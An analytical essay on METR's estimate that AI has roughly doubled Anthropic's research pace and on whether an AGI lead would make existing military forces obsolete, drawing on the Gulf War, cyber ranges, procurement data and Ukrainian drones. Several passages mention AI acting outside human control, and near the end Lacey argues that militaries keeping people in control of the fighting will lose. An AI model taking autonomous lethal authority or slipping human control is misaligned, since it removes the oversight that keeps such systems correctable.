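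People are also bad at judging how much AI speeds them up. METR showed this in a 2025 trial, whose abstract appears in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. Sixteen experienced programmers did 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. They expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they estimated that it had cut their time by 20 percent, but tasks actually took 19 percent longer with AI. The tools they used are long out of date, so the result doesn't show how current models affect programmers' speed, but nobody has shown that people have since become better at judging that effect.

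Even an accurate estimate of how much AI speeds up work can overstate how much value it adds. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI, but the median gain in the value of the work was 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. One reason is that people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, mentions colleagues who had AI diagram how a project's tasks depended on each other, or redo a whole statistical analysis for a single check.

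Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests a stricter way to interpret such claims. A fourfold gain would mean that Anthropic would be equally happy to give up all AI assistance in exchange for its technical staff working four hours for every hour that passed. The speedup would apply to meetings, thinking and writing as well as coding. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the post, thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's AI was helping that much in the spring.

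Kwa tried to avoid self-reports by starting from the amount of code. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. If researchers used to spend a share β of their time coding, and code output rises by a factor M, a standard economic model gives

researcher speed-up = M^β

With M = 8 and β = 0.5, researchers get as much done as if they worked 2.8 times as fast. Research also needs computing power for experiments, so the company as a whole gains less. Kwa uses a formula from Greenblatt in which the pace of research and development rises with labour to the power 0.55:

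2.83^0.55 = 1.77

An eightfold rise in code thus implies only a 1.8-fold rise in the pace of research. Even that could be too high, because AI tends to write longer code for the same job. If Anthropic's code were 1.83 times as long as before, which is Kwa's uncertain central estimate from the 2025 trial, the useful increase in code would be 4.4-fold, and the same two formulas would give a rise of about 1.5-fold in the pace of research. The estimate could also be too low, because Kwa assumed that AI helped only with code. He presents the result as his own opinion, and some colleagues disagree with it.

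Cotra works in the opposite direction, using the measured doubling of overall progress to estimate how much the researchers' labour has sped up. She had already calculated that labour must go 4 to 9 times as fast to double overall progress. For October she guesses about 10 times, because faster progress also uses up the easier ideas faster. She says this "lines up surprisingly well" with the 12-fold gains that employees report.

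The agreement is less impressive than it looks. By Kwa's formula, a tenfold speed-up from coding alone would require a hundredfold rise in code output. Cotra's number can be right only if AI also helps enormously with choosing experiments and interpreting results. If it doesn't, either METR's estimate of a doubling is too high or something besides AI labour accounts for more of the doubling than METR thinks.

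### How much research AI does on its own

Another measure is the share of work that AI does with little human input. Anthropic reported in September that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February. In a comment that Zvi quotes, Benjamin Todd extends this trend and expects Claude to lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and perhaps do nearly all of it by the end of that year. However, Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and leading a project under human supervision still falls short of replacing the supervisor.

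The 26 percent can't explain much of the doubling by itself. If AI did 26 percent of the work instantly and the rest went at the old speed, the speed-up would be only 1 / 0.74, or about 1.35. Most of the gain must therefore come from AI assisting people with the rest of the work, as Anthropic's staff told METR. They saw some signs that fully autonomous work will soon matter more.

OpenAI said on 6 September that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". This is a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that month that, among the agents' tasks of four to eight hours counted as successes, more than half had needed a person to intervene.

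An independent test found a similar limit. In two case studies reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Opus 4.8 research questions from unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had much the same outcome.

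Two papers are a tiny sample, and Anthropic has trained stronger models since. The failures still fit METR's account of Anthropic, in which AI speeds up researchers a great deal but, in McCandlish's summary, can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. A company still needs its researchers if its AI can write any experiment but can't tell which ones are worth running, so the feedback loop still depends on people.

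### From a doubled pace to superintelligence

Cotra calls METR's report the most important update on AI risk in the last couple of years. She argues that if the acceleration compounds, the naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. She works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report.

How much a year of progress would bring depends on what happens to the pace. Starting from twice the old rate, simple arithmetic gives these illustrations:

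| Pace over the next year | Progress in that year, measured at the old rate |
|---|---|
| Stays at 2 times the old rate | 2 years |
| Doubles once, from 2 to 4 | 2.9 years |
| Doubles every three months, from 2 to 32 | 10.8 years |

The published data can't distinguish between these cases. METR compared the growth rate before October 2025 with the rate after it, and the margin of error on the ratio is already large. Finding out whether the newer rate is rising would take more models or more precise scores. METR reports signs of this in its summary but gives no numbers. Nobody knows how many years of progress separate current models from superintelligence, so we couldn't work out the date even from the last row of the table.

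Cotra points out that the easier ideas run out. AI therefore has to give researchers more and more help just to keep progress at twice the old rate. If the pace stayed at double for another year, that would be good evidence that the loop was getting stronger.

Naam offered a much less dramatic explanation for the first part of the acceleration, which was that Anthropic had caught up with other companies. In April he converted Anthropic's index scores for the Mythos preview to Epoch's scale and compared them with those companies' models. Mythos broke Anthropic's trend but not the industry's, because earlier Claude models had scored well below OpenAI's and Mythos was only narrowly ahead. Greenblatt questioned whether the comparison was meaningful, and Zvi replied that Claude models have the same relative weaknesses on the index each time, so they should be compared with each other.

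Zvi's reply is right about Anthropic's own progress, but Naam's comparison is more relevant to a leap in AI as a whole. A company that trails its rivals can copy methods that others have already tried. If copying produced part of the doubling, Anthropic's pace should fall once it has nothing left to copy. This is a concrete version of METR's worry about the baseline. However, Naam made his comparison seven months before METR's report, and catching up can't explain gains that Anthropic has made since moving ahead.

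Tadepalli's objection, published after METR's report, also applies to Cotra's extrapolation, since faster AI research may not soon produce top expertise in other fields. Zvi wasn't surprised by METR's result and changed his views only slightly. According to him, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration. Careful forecasters who were that far off have good reason to shorten their timelines. That is still far from expecting superintelligence within a year, which would require the feedback loop to keep strengthening and to extend to work that computers can't grade.

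### Unreleased models and apparent jumps

Outsiders usually measure progress by release dates, which can make steady work look like a jump. Suppose a company finishes one model in January but releases it in June, then finishes another in July and releases it immediately. The second model is six months of work ahead of the first, but the public sees them one month apart, so progress looks six times as fast as it was.

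Differences in how long Anthropic had each model before making it public may have exaggerated the jump from Opus 4.6 to the Mythos preview. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* measured progress from the release of Opus 4.6 in February to the announcement of Mythos in April. It converted the rise in index score to an increase in the 50 percent time horizon from 12 hours to 87. But Kwa thinks Anthropic's staff probably had Opus 4.6 in the last quarter of 2025 and the Mythos preview in the first quarter of 2026, so they may have had the two models more than two months apart. The different delays explain only part of the jump, since Mythos was also a much larger model.

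Delays in releasing models can also hide an acceleration. METR's data on newer internal models make it hard to argue that Mythos was a single step up and that the pace has otherwise stayed the same, though Zvi explains that one can still argue this from public models alone. Because of these data, METR's estimate is 1.9 instead of the 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 card. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. Customers got a variant of Model 3 in November, when the company's researchers already had Model 4.

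If a company is progressing twice as fast as before, a two-month delay in releasing a model equals four months of progress at the old rate. The gap between what the company has and what the public can see therefore grows as progress accelerates, even if the company releases every model as promptly as before. For now, the gap at Anthropic seems to be months long, which is enough to surprise a competitor but too short to conceal a whole generation of technology.

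Outsiders can check part of METR's finding as Anthropic releases its next few models. If Anthropic is now at the frontier and still improving at double its old pace, those models should score clearly above the trend line of Epoch's public index. If they stay on the line, catching up to the frontier will look like a better explanation for much of the doubling.

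## The argument that an AGI lead would make existing forces obsolete

A company that pulls far ahead in AI research still has only a model on its servers, and it isn't obvious what that lead would do to an enemy's army. Aschenbrenner answers at length in *The Free World Must Prevail*, one of his *Situational Awareness* essays. His argument runs as follows:

1. One side builds superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, and keeps a lead of months or years.
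2. It sets billions of automated scientists and engineers to work on weapons, and they get through decades of military research in a few years.
3. A technological lead of 20 to 30 years decides a war, as the American-led coalition showed against Iraq in 1991.
4. Militaries without superintelligence therefore become "hopelessly outclassed" within a matter of years.

AGI at the level of skilled humans wouldn't make existing forces obsolete unless a fast takeoff followed. The argument also allows this to take years, which is slower than obsolescence "at once". Aschenbrenner adds a faster version, in which a lead of "mere months" is enough because the first superintelligent systems could shut down a rival's forces by hacking. He concedes that nobody knows the limits of science or how much friction would slow things down, but he doubts the winner would need anything godlike.

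Writers on this subject also mean different things by winning. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of a "decisive strategic advantage" as one large enough for complete world domination. Amodei writes only of "robust military superiority". An army can be clearly superior while its rival's forces keep much of their value, so Amodei's phrase doesn't imply that those forces are obsolete. Aschenbrenner expects "complete dominance", which is much closer to Bostrom's definition.

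### How fast military research could go

Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), of the American nuclear weapons laboratory Los Alamos, give some evidence in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* that AI can compress decades of research. They compare AI's results with the earlier pace in the same fields. Between 1994 and 2016, the accuracy of computer predictions for the most complex proteins rose from about 14 to 32 percent. At that rate, researchers would have taken until the 2070s to reach the accuracy that DeepMind's AlphaFold achieved in 2020. AI also found nearly 400,000 new stable materials. Researchers had been finding about 2,500 a year, so matching that total would have taken them 160 years.

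These were big advances in computation, but most of the materials are only predictions. Someone still has to make each one and test whether it survives on a hypersonic missile.

Generous and colleagues imagine half a dozen mathematicians, each paid $20,000 a month, who together produce one promising idea a year for a very hard problem, at a cost of about $1.4 million. AI agents could generate and test a thousand candidates for a few hundred dollars, or well under a dollar each, so they would cost less per successful idea even if each of their ideas were a million times less likely to work. This holds only where a computer can check the answer cheaply. A coating that hides an aircraft from radar, for example, needs test flights, which cost the same whether a person or an AI came up with it.

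Compressing a century of military progress into less than a decade would require a speed-up of more than tenfold in all the fields involved. METR estimated a twofold speed-up at Anthropic for software research tasks that a computer can grade.

Generous and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that they knew of no AI breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority, though they noted that a country with one would keep it secret. They expect AI to weaken or get around parts of the present defence system, and they recommend strengthening that system and adding new elements to it. This advice suggests that they do not expect the system to become worthless soon.

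### The Gulf War comparison

Aschenbrenner cites the Gulf War's ground campaign of February 1991 as evidence that a technological lead of decades is decisive. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in, yet it lost in 100 hours. By his figures, the coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. He attributes the difference to guided weapons, early stealth aircraft, and better sensors and tank sights.

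The explanation for this result is disputed. In *Victory Misunderstood* (1996), Biddle rejects both the usual account, which credits the coalition's technology, and its main rival, which blames Iraq's poor morale, training and numbers. In a later *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"* (1997), he argues that skill and technology strengthened each other. According to the Ashbrook Center's *Transformation*, he saw the gap in skill as the main cause and thought technology mainly helped the coalition exploit Iraqi mistakes. For example, sights that can see through a dust storm let a crew destroy a badly hidden tank at long range, but they help much less against a well-hidden one.

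Others drew the opposite lesson from the same four days. Dupuy Institute's *Technology And The Human Factor In War* (2018) describes "technocrats" who thought technology had made Iraq's recent combat experience against Iran irrelevant, and a smaller group who credited the coalition's training and dedication. We can't tell from this war alone which explanation is right, because the coalition had both advantages. But if Biddle is even partly right, a technological lead of the same size would achieve less against a skilled opponent. Aschenbrenner has in mind a lead over China, whose forces may be more skilled than Iraq's were.

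The 100 hours also cover only the end of a much longer effort. The National Interest's *The War America's Enemies Study That Changed Everything* (2017) recounts that an air campaign of five to six weeks came first. Before that, the United States spent more than five months moving its forces to the Gulf. The American military had built up its stock of precision weapons during the 1970s and 1980s, according to a paper published by NIDS, Japan's defence research institute. The coalition's lead was therefore in equipment that it already owned and that its crews had trained on for years, whereas the leader in Aschenbrenner's scenario would begin with designs.

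The Gulf War is good evidence that a large lead in fielded weapons can wreck an army in weeks, but old equipment kept some value on both sides. About nine-tenths of the bombs that American aircraft dropped were unguided. Iraq's army was no match for the coalition, but in March 1991 Saddam Hussein used what remained of it, including tanks and helicopters, to crush uprisings in the south and north of the country. He stayed in power for twelve more years.

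### Wonder weapons and slower shifts

RAND's list of AGI's national security problems has five entries: a wonder weapon that gives a sudden advantage, a gradual systemic shift in military power, dangerous weapons in the hands of nonexperts, AI that acts outside human control, and instability caused by the race itself. Only the wonder weapon could make existing forces obsolete quickly. For the systemic shift, Mitre argues from the history of military innovation that being able to adopt a technology matters more than making the breakthrough first. He also wants the government to have plans ready in case China gets ahead through technological surprise.

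In ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, calls AI a general-purpose technology, like electricity or the combustion engine, and thinks looking for its equivalent of the atomic bomb misses the point. A general-purpose technology changes military power directly, through new equipment, and indirectly, by making a country richer. Horowitz questions whether AGI will arrive at a single moment that brings a jump in capability, and he thinks people confuse a technical breakthrough with a government's adoption of it.

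The combustion engine is a useful case because it eventually made horses, an important part of armies, obsolete. Tanks first fought in 1916, but Germany still took more than 600,000 horses into the Soviet Union in 1941. By then it had excellent tanks but far too few trucks.

Aschenbrenner would reply that humans designed, built and adopted those engines at human speed. Horowitz accepts part of this. If AGI amounted to 10,000 Einsteins who never got tired, he says, it would produce many breakthroughs, perhaps in batteries, stealth materials or submarine detection. His doubt is about timing. Nobody can know beforehand which breakthroughs will come, or when, so a military can't retire a fleet in anticipation of them.

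Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, take the idea of a wonder weapon more seriously. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They describe two levels of advantage. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could subdue its rivals without disturbing nuclear deterrence, perhaps with a cyberweapon that suddenly destroyed their critical infrastructure. A "strategic monopoly" would overturn the nuclear balance as well. Like Aschenbrenner, they see superintelligence more as a way to speed up the invention of all weapons than as a weapon itself.

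They liken a country that alone had superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because Cortés took the Aztec capital in 1521 with tens of thousands of Indigenous allies as well as fewer than a thousand Spaniards, and smallpox had already killed much of the city's population. His allies fought mostly with the same kinds of weapons as the Aztecs, so the strong claim implies that their forces were obsolete too. Steel, guns and horses helped Cortés a great deal, but he couldn't have won without these allies.

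The main proposal of Hendrycks and colleagues also gives existing forces a new use. They expect states to sabotage any rival project that seems close to dominance, with methods that could range from covert cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centres. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction. A missile that can reach a data centre would be most valuable just before a rival became dominant, while a strike could still prevent it.

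Horowitz thinks a strike of this kind is unlikely. The attacker would have to believe that AGI is a finish line, that coming second is worth nothing, and that it knows what to hit and when. A leader who doubted any of these would probably try to catch up instead of starting a war with a nuclear power. But Karl Mueller, in an essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI, whether or not they are right. If so, belief in the strong claim could lead to war even if the claim is false.

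### A Chinese military view

Chinese officers have considered the same argument. In *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, a full-page article in the Chinese military's official newspaper, Rong and Hu (2025) reject the view that AI can only make existing weapons somewhat better. Both teach at China's National Defense University, and Hu Xiaofeng, who held the rank of major general, designed the military's first large computer wargaming system. They expect AGI to be disruptive because it would react faster than people and, more importantly, speed up science. They also tell readers to prepare for "an adversary's AGI surprise strike".

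This is close to Aschenbrenner's view, but Rong and Hu express more doubts. They think AGI could reduce miscalculation in war but also make its users overconfident, and that the technology gap between countries could push some of them to field immature weapons. They also see a dilemma over control, because AGI would lose much of its deterrent effect without the authority to fire, but giving it that authority would let machines decide who dies. Keeping a person in charge of each shot would give up some of the speed that was supposed to be decisive.

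The article doesn't show what China's leaders think. In a conclusion added to the English version, its translator sees no follow-up in the Chinese military's writing, which shifted to practical matters such as buying and connecting systems.

### Cyber operations

A sudden advance in AI would have its fastest effects where software can do damage by itself, which is why so many of these arguments focus on cyberattacks. Mitre asks what the American government would do if a company announced a model equal to a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 percent.

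Current models have shown real ability to carry out cyberattacks in tests. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, runs models on ranges, which are simulated networks built for practice attacks. In April 2026 it reported that the Mythos preview was the first model to take over its simulated company network from start to finish. Mythos completed all 32 steps of the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps per attempt.

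A range lacks many of the things that make a real target hard to attack. Nobody was defending this one during the attack, and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms. The institute said it therefore couldn't tell whether Mythos could attack a well-defended system. A military network may also use unusual equipment that the attacker has never seen. An attacker who fails once may lose access to a real network for good, whereas a model on a range can start again.

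The record of cyberwar also gives reason for caution about what cyberattacks could achieve. In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), the political scientist Alex Weisiger points out that no cyberattack has ever disabled a whole society, even in Ukraine, where Russia had every reason to use its full capabilities. Rong and Hu similarly think that countries once expected too much of cyberweapons. Horowitz warns against imagining "magic cyber weapons" that can break into any network on demand.

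Weisiger adds that no reliable method gets an AGI across an air gap, the physical separation of a network from the internet. An air gap makes an attack slower and less certain but doesn't rule it out. Stuxnet, the sabotage program discovered in 2010, reached an isolated Iranian nuclear plant, but Horowitz describes this as very hard to achieve, and the program damaged one kind of machine at one site.

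Those who expect a decisive advantage have a good reason to discount the historical record. Past cyberattacks needed scarce experts, and a state with AI equivalent to a million experts could attempt far more. But defenders can also use AI to find and fix flaws, so the size of the advantage depends on how far their AI lags behind the attacker's.

Disabling everything is also much harder than disabling most things. Suppose a country has 200 systems that could strike back, and an attack disables each one with 99 percent probability. If the outcomes are independent, two systems survive on average, and the chance that none survives is 0.99²⁰⁰, or 13 percent. If all 200 share one flaw, they could fail together, and the chance that none survives could be as high as 99 percent. The success of Mitre's "splendid" strike, which is supposed to prevent any cyber retaliation, therefore depends heavily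 on how much the defender's systems have in common. For this reason, a mixture of old and new equipment may be safer than a uniform modern network.

### Intelligence, planning and command

Shashank Joshi, *The Economist*'s defence editor, divides military AI into insight, autonomy and decision support in his conversation with Horowitz. Insight includes finding tanks in satellite images. Decision support combines phone records, radar images and other reports to help commanders act sooner. Insight and decision support run mainly on computers that armies already have or can rent, so a better model could improve them without a new weapon.

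Weisiger doubts that smarter planning would be decisive, because a competent enemy avoids being predictable. Suppose an attacker can take either of two roads and the defender can block only one. If the attacker chooses by tossing a coin, even the most intelligent defender will block the right road only half the time.

Better information can, however. If AI reads the satellite images well enough to identify the road 80 percent of the time, and the defender guesses the rest of the time, the defender is right in

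0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, or 90 percent of cases.

Weisiger's argument works well against the idea that AGI would win through better planning, but it is weaker if AGI's advantage lies in detection. On land, a software leap might matter most in the contest Mitre describes between hiders and finders. Hiders can respond by using decoys and moving less, but this also slows an army down.

Some plans remain gambles even with excellent information. In 1940 Germany beat France by sending its main attack through the Ardennes. Weisiger argues that the French and British could have cut off and encircled the attackers if they had understood the plan sooner. An AGI might have picked the best plan available, but that plan would still have been a gamble. Attacking a well-prepared defence would still mean losing lives and equipment, even if an AGI found the route with the fewest losses.

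Faster planning also helps less when carrying out the plan takes most of the time. If a staff takes 6 hours to plan a move and the brigade takes 18 hours to carry it out, instant planning shortens the operation by a quarter. This helps far more in air defence, where a missile arrives in minutes. Weisiger accepts that AI operating at superhuman speed could overwhelm local defences with drones or expose everything on a battlefield. But he expects the enemy to adapt, as both sides in Ukraine have done with jamming and netting, and he expects the side with the AGI lead to lose equipment constantly and depend on resupply.

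Weisiger and Aschenbrenner disagree mostly about how far ahead of its rival an army with AGI would be. Weisiger compares it with an advanced army that uses lesser AI and so would already have many of the benefits of speed. Against an army that has hardly adopted AI, he too expects a widening gap, and he cites the later Iraq War as a warning. Aschenbrenner would say that a rival two years behind on superintelligence would be in Iraq's position, however modern it looks today.

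Even a crushing victory might not give the winner what it wanted. American forces were far stronger than their opponents in Afghanistan and Iraq but couldn't impose the kind of government Washington wanted. Weisiger thinks AGI could make imposing a government harder, because people who suspect that every persuasive message is machine propaganda may resist more stubbornly.

### How long a lead has to last

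Suppose the leader's military research runs c times as fast as before, while the rival's stays at the old pace until it catches up in AI. A lead of L years then produces

gap in military technology = (c − 1) × L

The table applies this to a tenfold speed-up, which is roughly what Aschenbrenner's compressed century implies. It also gives the speed-up needed for a gap of 20 years, the low end of his Gulf War estimate.

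| Lead in AI | Gap at a tenfold speed-up | Speed-up needed for a 20-year gap |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.3 years | 81 times |
| 7 months | 5.3 years | 35 times |
| 1 year | 9 years | 21 times |
| 2 years | 18 years | 11 times |
| 3 years | 27 years | 8 times |

If research went ten times as fast, a lead of a little over two years would produce a gap like that of 1991, which is consistent with Aschenbrenner's "a year or two or three". His "mere months" would be enough only if research went at least 35 times as fast, or if hacking gave the same advantage without new weapons.

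Known leads are much shorter than two years. OpenAI's Astra, released in September 2026, beat Anthropic's June record on the Epoch Capabilities Index by 4.5 points, or about four months of progress at the recent rate. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American models by an average of seven months since 2023. Jordan Schneider, who interviewed Horowitz and Joshi for ChinaTalk, puts the lag closer to three months, based on the Chinese company DeepSeek, and contrasts it with the lag of about three years for the hydrogen bomb.

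A lead could grow if AI research became self-accelerating, or end suddenly if a rival stole the model. Aschenbrenner thinks such a theft would be easy given AI companies' security in 2024, and that China could then start its own intelligence explosion. But the rival would still need chips to run the model. According to the translator's introduction to Rong and Hu's article, the head of Alibaba's Qwen team put American labs' computing power at 10 to 100 times that of Chinese labs. A rival with a tenth of the chips could run only about a tenth as many automated researchers.

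The leader also has to put its discoveries into service before the rival does:

useful window = lead in AI + rival's time to field − leader's time to field

If both sides take two years to put AGI to military use, a seven-month lead in reaching AGI gives the leader a seven-month military advantage that begins two years after it reaches AGI. Until then, both sides have to rely on their existing forces. If the leader takes six months longer than its rival to put AGI to use, the advantage shrinks to one month. Horowitz worries that this could happen to the United States, where old budgeting systems and bureaucracy could waste a lead that American companies had won. He thinks China might reach AGI later but adopt its benefits faster.

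Winning a war also takes time. The Gulf War took almost seven months from the first American deployment to the ceasefire, even though the weapons were already built.

A lead of a few months would be useless for a new missile, but it could matter for a cyberattack because software takes less time to deploy. This is the strongest case for the "mere months" version of the argument. But the victim would start repairing the damage immediately. Shutting down an air defence network for three days is worth little to an attacker without aircraft, crews and fuel ready to exploit it, so the attacker's existing forces would become more valuable.

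### Which military AI a new model could upgrade

Armies could install much better software in many of their existing systems instead of replacing them. The table applies Joshi's categories to some typical equipment.

| System | What a better model could improve | What would stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite image analysis | Finding and identifying targets, including in old images | What the satellite can see and how often it passes |
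| Command and planning software | Combining reports and comparing plans | How fast units move, and who must approve a strike |
| Cyber defence | Finding flaws and repairing them | Old equipment that can't accept a repair |
| Attack drone with automatic guidance | Recognising and following a target, if the program fits on the drone's chip | Range, battery and explosive |
| Uncrewed submarine | Navigating and deciding alone | How poorly radio signals travel through water |
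| Missile in storage | Little, unless the maker designed it for new software | Motor, sensor and warhead |

Systems on servers are the easiest to upgrade, but an army still has to connect the new model to secret data and test it for new kinds of mistakes. Skipping the tests would be risky, because Weisiger expects an early military AGI to have blind spots that a motivated enemy could find and exploit. Generous and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the American defence establishment had little ability to use the most powerful models for many important needs, partly because it lacked the computers and partly because its purchasing was slow.

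Ukraine's small attack drones show how much software can improve the performance of largely unchanged aircraft. Joshi reports that average pilots hit their targets on perhaps 15 to 20 percent of flights, and elite pilots on up to 70 to 75 percent. When AI guides the last few hundred metres, or sometimes up to two kilometres, the rate is above 80 percent after about 30 minutes of training. An average unit therefore needs about 1.25 drones per hit instead of five to seven. The guidance also keeps working after jamming cuts the pilot's signal, so it restores value the drones had lost to jamming.

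Joshi's figures come from operators and companies, and manufacturers have an interest in reporting high ones. But the direction of the effect is plausible, and it is the opposite of what the strong claim implies. The new software made a cheap existing airframe several times as valuable and made the enemy's jammer less valuable.

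## From new designs to fielded forces, and the case of nuclear deterrence

A software update can reach thousands of drones in days, but a new missile or submarine has to go through many more steps before a commander can use it. Sean Lavelle, an engineering officer in the US Navy, lists them in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point. Troops notice a problem, someone thinks of a solution, laboratories confirm the science, engineers design a prototype, testers try it, and factories build it in quantity. AGI could shorten every step, but some much more than others.

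| Step | What AGI could shorten | What sets the floor |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Reading, theory, choosing what to try | Making samples and measuring them |
| Design | Drawings, calculations, checking that parts fit | Agreement on what the weapon must do |
| Prototype | Instructions for machining and assembly | Delivery of parts, and the building itself |
| Testing | Simulated trials, analysis of results | Test ranges, flights, prototypes to break |
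| Production | Factory layout, scheduling, fault-finding | Building and equipping factories, suppliers |
| Training and doctrine | Simulators, manuals, war games | Practice time for crews and whole units |

Skilled people are now the hardest input to find at every step. Lavelle expects AGI to make thinking abundant, so that laboratories, test ranges, factories and battlefield data become the scarce inputs. He also thinks military innovation could take weeks instead of decades, which is hard to reconcile with those shortages unless the weapon is very simple to build.

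AI may shorten testing more than one would expect, because fast simulations let designers reject bad ideas before building them. Generous and colleagues report that FourCastNet, an AI weather model, runs 45,000 times as fast as traditional simulations, and they treat weather as representative of the physics behind many modern weapons. Faster computers alone wouldn't have provided that gain until about 2045. But a model like this is trained on past observations, which don't exist for a missile that flies in a new way, so more original weapons need more physical testing.

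Some faults appear only in combat. The P-51 fighter of the Second World War at first had poor range and performed badly at high altitude. After pilots reported this, engineers fitted the Merlin engine, which made the plane one of the best fighters of the war.

Training and doctrine involve many people. James Fearon, a political scientist, points out in his essay for Kreps and colleagues that a brilliant design for drone swarms would still require factories, and then thousands of decisions about how to use the swarms. The people making those decisions have different goals and knowledge. Even if AGI could propose a good plan, every squadron and supply depot would still have to carry it out.

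### A ten-year programme with instant design

Suppose a programme takes three years to design a weapon, three to test it and four to produce it. If AGI makes design instant, the programme still takes seven years. The table shows results for different testing and production times.

| Case | Design | Testing | Production | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 3 years | 3 years | 4 years | 10 years |
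| Instant design | 0 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Instant design, testing halved | 0 | 1.5 | 4 | 5.5 |
| Instant design, production halved | 0 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Instant design, both halved | 0 | 1.5 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Instant design, both cut to one year | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Instant design, testing doubled | 0 | 6 | 4 | 10 |

In the last row, testers need twice as long because no person fully understands the design, and the whole gain disappears.

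Real programmes take longer than ten years on average. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, covers 75 major weapon programmes in its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026). Of these, 43 had reached initial operational capability, which usually means that some units have the weapon in a basic usable form and can operate and maintain it. Those 43 programmes took an average of 132 months, or 11 years, to get there. Another 17 haven't reached it yet and are expected to take an average of 149 months. If design took 30 percent of the time, as in the example, making it instant would cut these averages to about 92 and 104 months.

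Both averages are still around eight years, and they cover only the time until the first units get the weapon. Replacing a whole fleet takes longer. GAO also expects its average to rise, because the current figure leaves out six delayed programmes that don't have new dates yet.

Subtracting the design phase may underestimate how much time AGI could save, though, because bad designs cause delays later. The US Navy spent years struggling with an unstable design for its Constellation-class frigate, and in November 2025 it cut the class from 20 ships to two. An AGI that finished a correct design before construction began would have saved years in the shipyard as well.

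The Pentagon also has a faster route, which is supposed to deliver a prototype or a fielded weapon within five years. Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of the 40 programmes GAO counted on this route started with immature technologies, and some programmes finished without a weapon that troops could use. A radically new weapon designed by an AGI would have the same problem, because its technology would be immature until somebody had built it and shown that it worked.

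Weapons development gives some support to the weak form of the obsolescence claim. GAO warns that programmes fix their requirements years ahead and so risk delivering weapons that are already obsolete. The Army cancelled its M-10 Booker combat vehicle after more than seven years of development, as part of an effort to stop buying obsolete systems. AGI may threaten a weapon halfway through development more than one already in service, because nobody is using the unfinished weapon yet and its buyer can still save most of the money by cancelling it.

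### Drones and software updates

The American average is eleven years, but other countries have armed themselves much faster. In Small Wars Journal's *Humanity's Last Order* (2026), James Lacey, a professor at the Marine Corps War College, argues that analysts overstate physical bottlenecks. He reports that Ukraine, with an economy 1/125 the size of America's, makes eight million drones a year and aims to double that within a year.

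Ukraine began making small drones that a pilot steers through a camera in workshops, without waiting for large factories, and production grew to more than two million a year, according to Denain and Rivière's report for Epoch AI, *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (2026). They estimate that the world produced about 16 million drones of all kinds in 2025, so Lacey's figure for Ukraine alone would be half of that. The two counts may not cover the same year or the same kinds of drone, and both are rough.

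Design is also quick. Ukrainian makers often change a drone's radio or guidance within weeks of meeting a new kind of jamming. They can do this because the parts are cheap and commercially available, they can test new designs at the front, and a failed drone costs so little that an army can accept one that fails on half its flights. Testing, production and training happen at the same time. A navy can't develop a submarine this way, because failures could kill the crew.

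Artillery shells show what happens when production is the main constraint. The design was decades old and demand was urgent, but Denain and Rivière estimate that American and European output grew only 1.7-fold a year after Russia's full-scale invasion. AGI would have saved no design time, though it might have helped the factories expand.

Software updates skip most of the chain because the hardware is already in service. Lacey writes that Maven, an American system that combines hundreds of data sources, sped up targeting fivefold, and that adding Anthropic's Claude sped it up another tenfold. He says this made it possible to plan and carry out more than 13,000 strikes on Iran in 38 days, or about 340 a day. He doesn't explain how the fiftyfold speed-up was measured. Even if the figure is right, the strikes used existing aircraft and missiles.

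Military software can also take as long to build as a warship. The Pentagon spent over 13 years and more than $7 billion on a new ground control system for its GPS satellites, and in late 2025 the Air Force's acquisition chief recommended cancelling it. GAO had found in 2019 that the programme wasn't acting on feedback from users, which left a growing list of unsolved problems. AGI could probably write such a system much faster, but somebody would still have to find out what the operators needed.

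Lacey expects an AGI war to open with millions of drones fighting too fast for any person to follow, and he thinks any side that keeps people in control of the fighting will lose. He still wants a large conventional force, because he thinks the losing side may refuse to give up, or both sides may run out of drones and missiles before either wins, and soldiers would then have to fight on the ground.

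### Robots that build robots

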